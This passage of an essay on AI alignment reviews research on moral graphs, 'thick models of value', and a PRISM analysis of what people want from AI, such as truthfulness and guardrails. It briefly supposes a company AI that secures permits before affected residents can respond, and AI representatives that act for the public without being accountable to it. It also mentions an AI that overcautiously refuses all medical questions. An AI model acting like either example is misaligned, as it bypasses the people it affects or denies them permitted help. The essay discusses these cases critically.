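This is better evidence than approval of an imaginary debate, because these people had taken part and could see the result. But the 89% who thought the graph was fair include people whose values won. If the winners were half of the participants and all of them thought it was fair, then 78% of the rest did too. That would still be high, but the people whose values lost gave up nothing, since no law or product depended on the outcome. Somebody also still has to turn the winning values into a reply to the girl, and people who agree that she should have support may disagree about what a supportive reply would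 say.

A more serious problem is that the interview may make agreement easier by leaving out what people disagree about. A devout participant might think that the Bible's instruction was the whole point and that talking to mentors is only a way of arriving at it, but the chatbot might record only the mentors. The method deliberately leaves out statements that come from ideology instead of personal values, but deciding which is which can itself be a moral judgement. Participants may also have accepted the chatbot's description of their values because it sounded good, as some people in Singapore seem to have done with an AI's medical recommendations.

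### Recording reasons as well as preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to the moral graph, and all three moral graph researchers worked on it. It argues that AI needs "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. A thick model should distinguish lasting values from passing wants, include shared norms, and help an AI extrapolate values to situations that people did not have in mind when they stated them.

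Edelman and colleagues compare thick models with two existing approaches. The first uses preferences, which record that someone chose A over B but not why. A person who puts career before family looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. As with idealization, they point out, anyone who corrects preferences for missing information or addiction has to bring in an outside view of what counts as a distortion.

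The second approach writes values down as plain text, as developers do in constitutions and model specifications. Suppose an AI is told to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three could count as helpful. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may prevent one kind of harm but also make the AI refuse all medical questions. This criticism is a little unfair to developers' current documents, which also give reasons and examples, but reasons in ordinary language can support more than one conclusion too.

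Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to give values more structure. Designers can restrict what counts as a value, for instance by leaving out things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth. They can require a value to be based on real practices or on moral situations someone has faced. They can check whether a value remains useful from different people's points of view. Or they can ask whether a value improves on an earlier one, perhaps by correcting an omission.

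The last idea is the most useful for new cases. Honesty and tact conflict when a friend asks for an opinion on a bad novel. Respect for the friend might explain why both matter and when one should take priority. If an AI knew only that its user ranked honesty above tact, it would give the same answer to a friend about to submit the novel and to one who had just printed 500 copies. It might be frank with the first and gentler with the second if it knew the user cared about respect.

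An accurate record of the woman's reasons would help her assistant in the same way. But if she misjudged those reasons, as people did in the study of email drafting, a neat explanation of her donation could mislead the assistant more than a record of payments alone, because the assistant would have less reason to ask her about them.

Edelman and colleagues also want AI to extrapolate the values of whole societies. They imagine a project that will displace many people, and a company's AI that secures the permits before those people can respond. Elected bodies would be too slow to react, so AI representatives with a structured model of the public's values would negotiate limits on the project without waiting for a poll. The researchers recognize that systems guessing what voters would approve aren't accountable to those voters, and they propose that the representatives give reasons people can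 check.

Such reasons would help people object afterwards, but nobody would have asked them beforehand. A conservative rule seems safer, such as a law that no permit takes effect until residents have had three months to respond, however quickly the AI fills in the forms. Edelman and colleagues warn that countries that keep to human decision-making may lose some of the benefits of AI. That loss might be worth avoiding for most permits, but this is harder to argue when people would lose their homes.

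They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their open questions include whether values recorded this way can reliably guide an AI in ways users would endorse, and whether moral graphs would work for larger and more varied populations.

### What people ask for in their own words

The three surveys of reflection gave people a list of options to rate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what people ask for without a list. It used PRISM, a collection of survey answers and chatbot conversations from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Each person had written two to five sentences on the core principles an AI should follow whatever the task. The answers averaged 40 words.

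Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. Helpfulness and friendliness came next, at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each. But people who asked for truth meant different things by it:

- Most simply asked for facts or accuracy, often with a request to avoid bias.
- Some wanted the AI to present "all sides" so that users could form their own opinions.
- Others wanted reliable sources, preferably with a consensus of experts behind them.
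- A smaller group referred to methods such as peer review and fact-checking.
- Some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and rejected "political correctness" or censorship.

Many people also wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure. The third and last groups could easily want opposite answers to the same question, because when experts reject a claim, someone in the last group may think the experts are suppressing it.

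This disagreement also affects idealization. Philosophers who ask what a person would want with full information assume the information is correct, but an AI has to decide which information is correct. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. An AI could predict that this user would choose vaccination after learning the facts, but the user would think the AI was planning to act on what they would want after believing propaganda.

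Other features divided people more openly. The table covers only those who mentioned each feature.

| Feature | Mentioned it | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |
| Influencing users or showing bias | 19% | 4% | 2% | 94% |

The last row comes closest to a shared demand about who should decide. Some people objected to bias, and others wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". These answers fit better with an assistant that asks than with one that acts on its own view of what is best for society, even though acting on that view was the favourite instruction in the third reflection survey. The two groups were different people, and a phrase like "the best societal outcome" may appeal to people who would never think to ask for it. Similarly,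 democracy was the favourite procedure when Hobbhahn and colleagues offered it, but nobody in PRISM brought it up. The PRISM question asked for characteristics and personality traits, which probably didn't make people think about who should settle moral disputes.

When people don't mention a value, it's hard to know why. The 51% who didn't ask for truthfulness presumably don't want to be misled, and may have taken truthfulness for granted. The counts also depend on who sorts the answers. Two people who sorted the same 10% of answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The people surveyed are a broader sample than most, but few are from poorer countries, and all of them could answer in English.

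What people ask for can also differ from what they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, of which nine contained at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes, presumably without noticing them. Training a model on those choices would make it less truthful, although truthfulness was the most common request. Stated preferences are probably the better guide here, because the choices depended on a mistake.

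Many respondents attached conditions to their requests. One wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and others wanted warnings that users could override. Some of this is to be expected, because the question invited them to consider different contexts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that developers could let models adapt to people with different values, which would settle many of these disagreements without any reflection procedure. One person could have a chatbot that jokes like a friend while another has one that sounds like a reference book. Adapting to each user would not settle what a government's AI adviser should put in an abortion law, or whether a chatbot should give one user information that could hurt somebody else.
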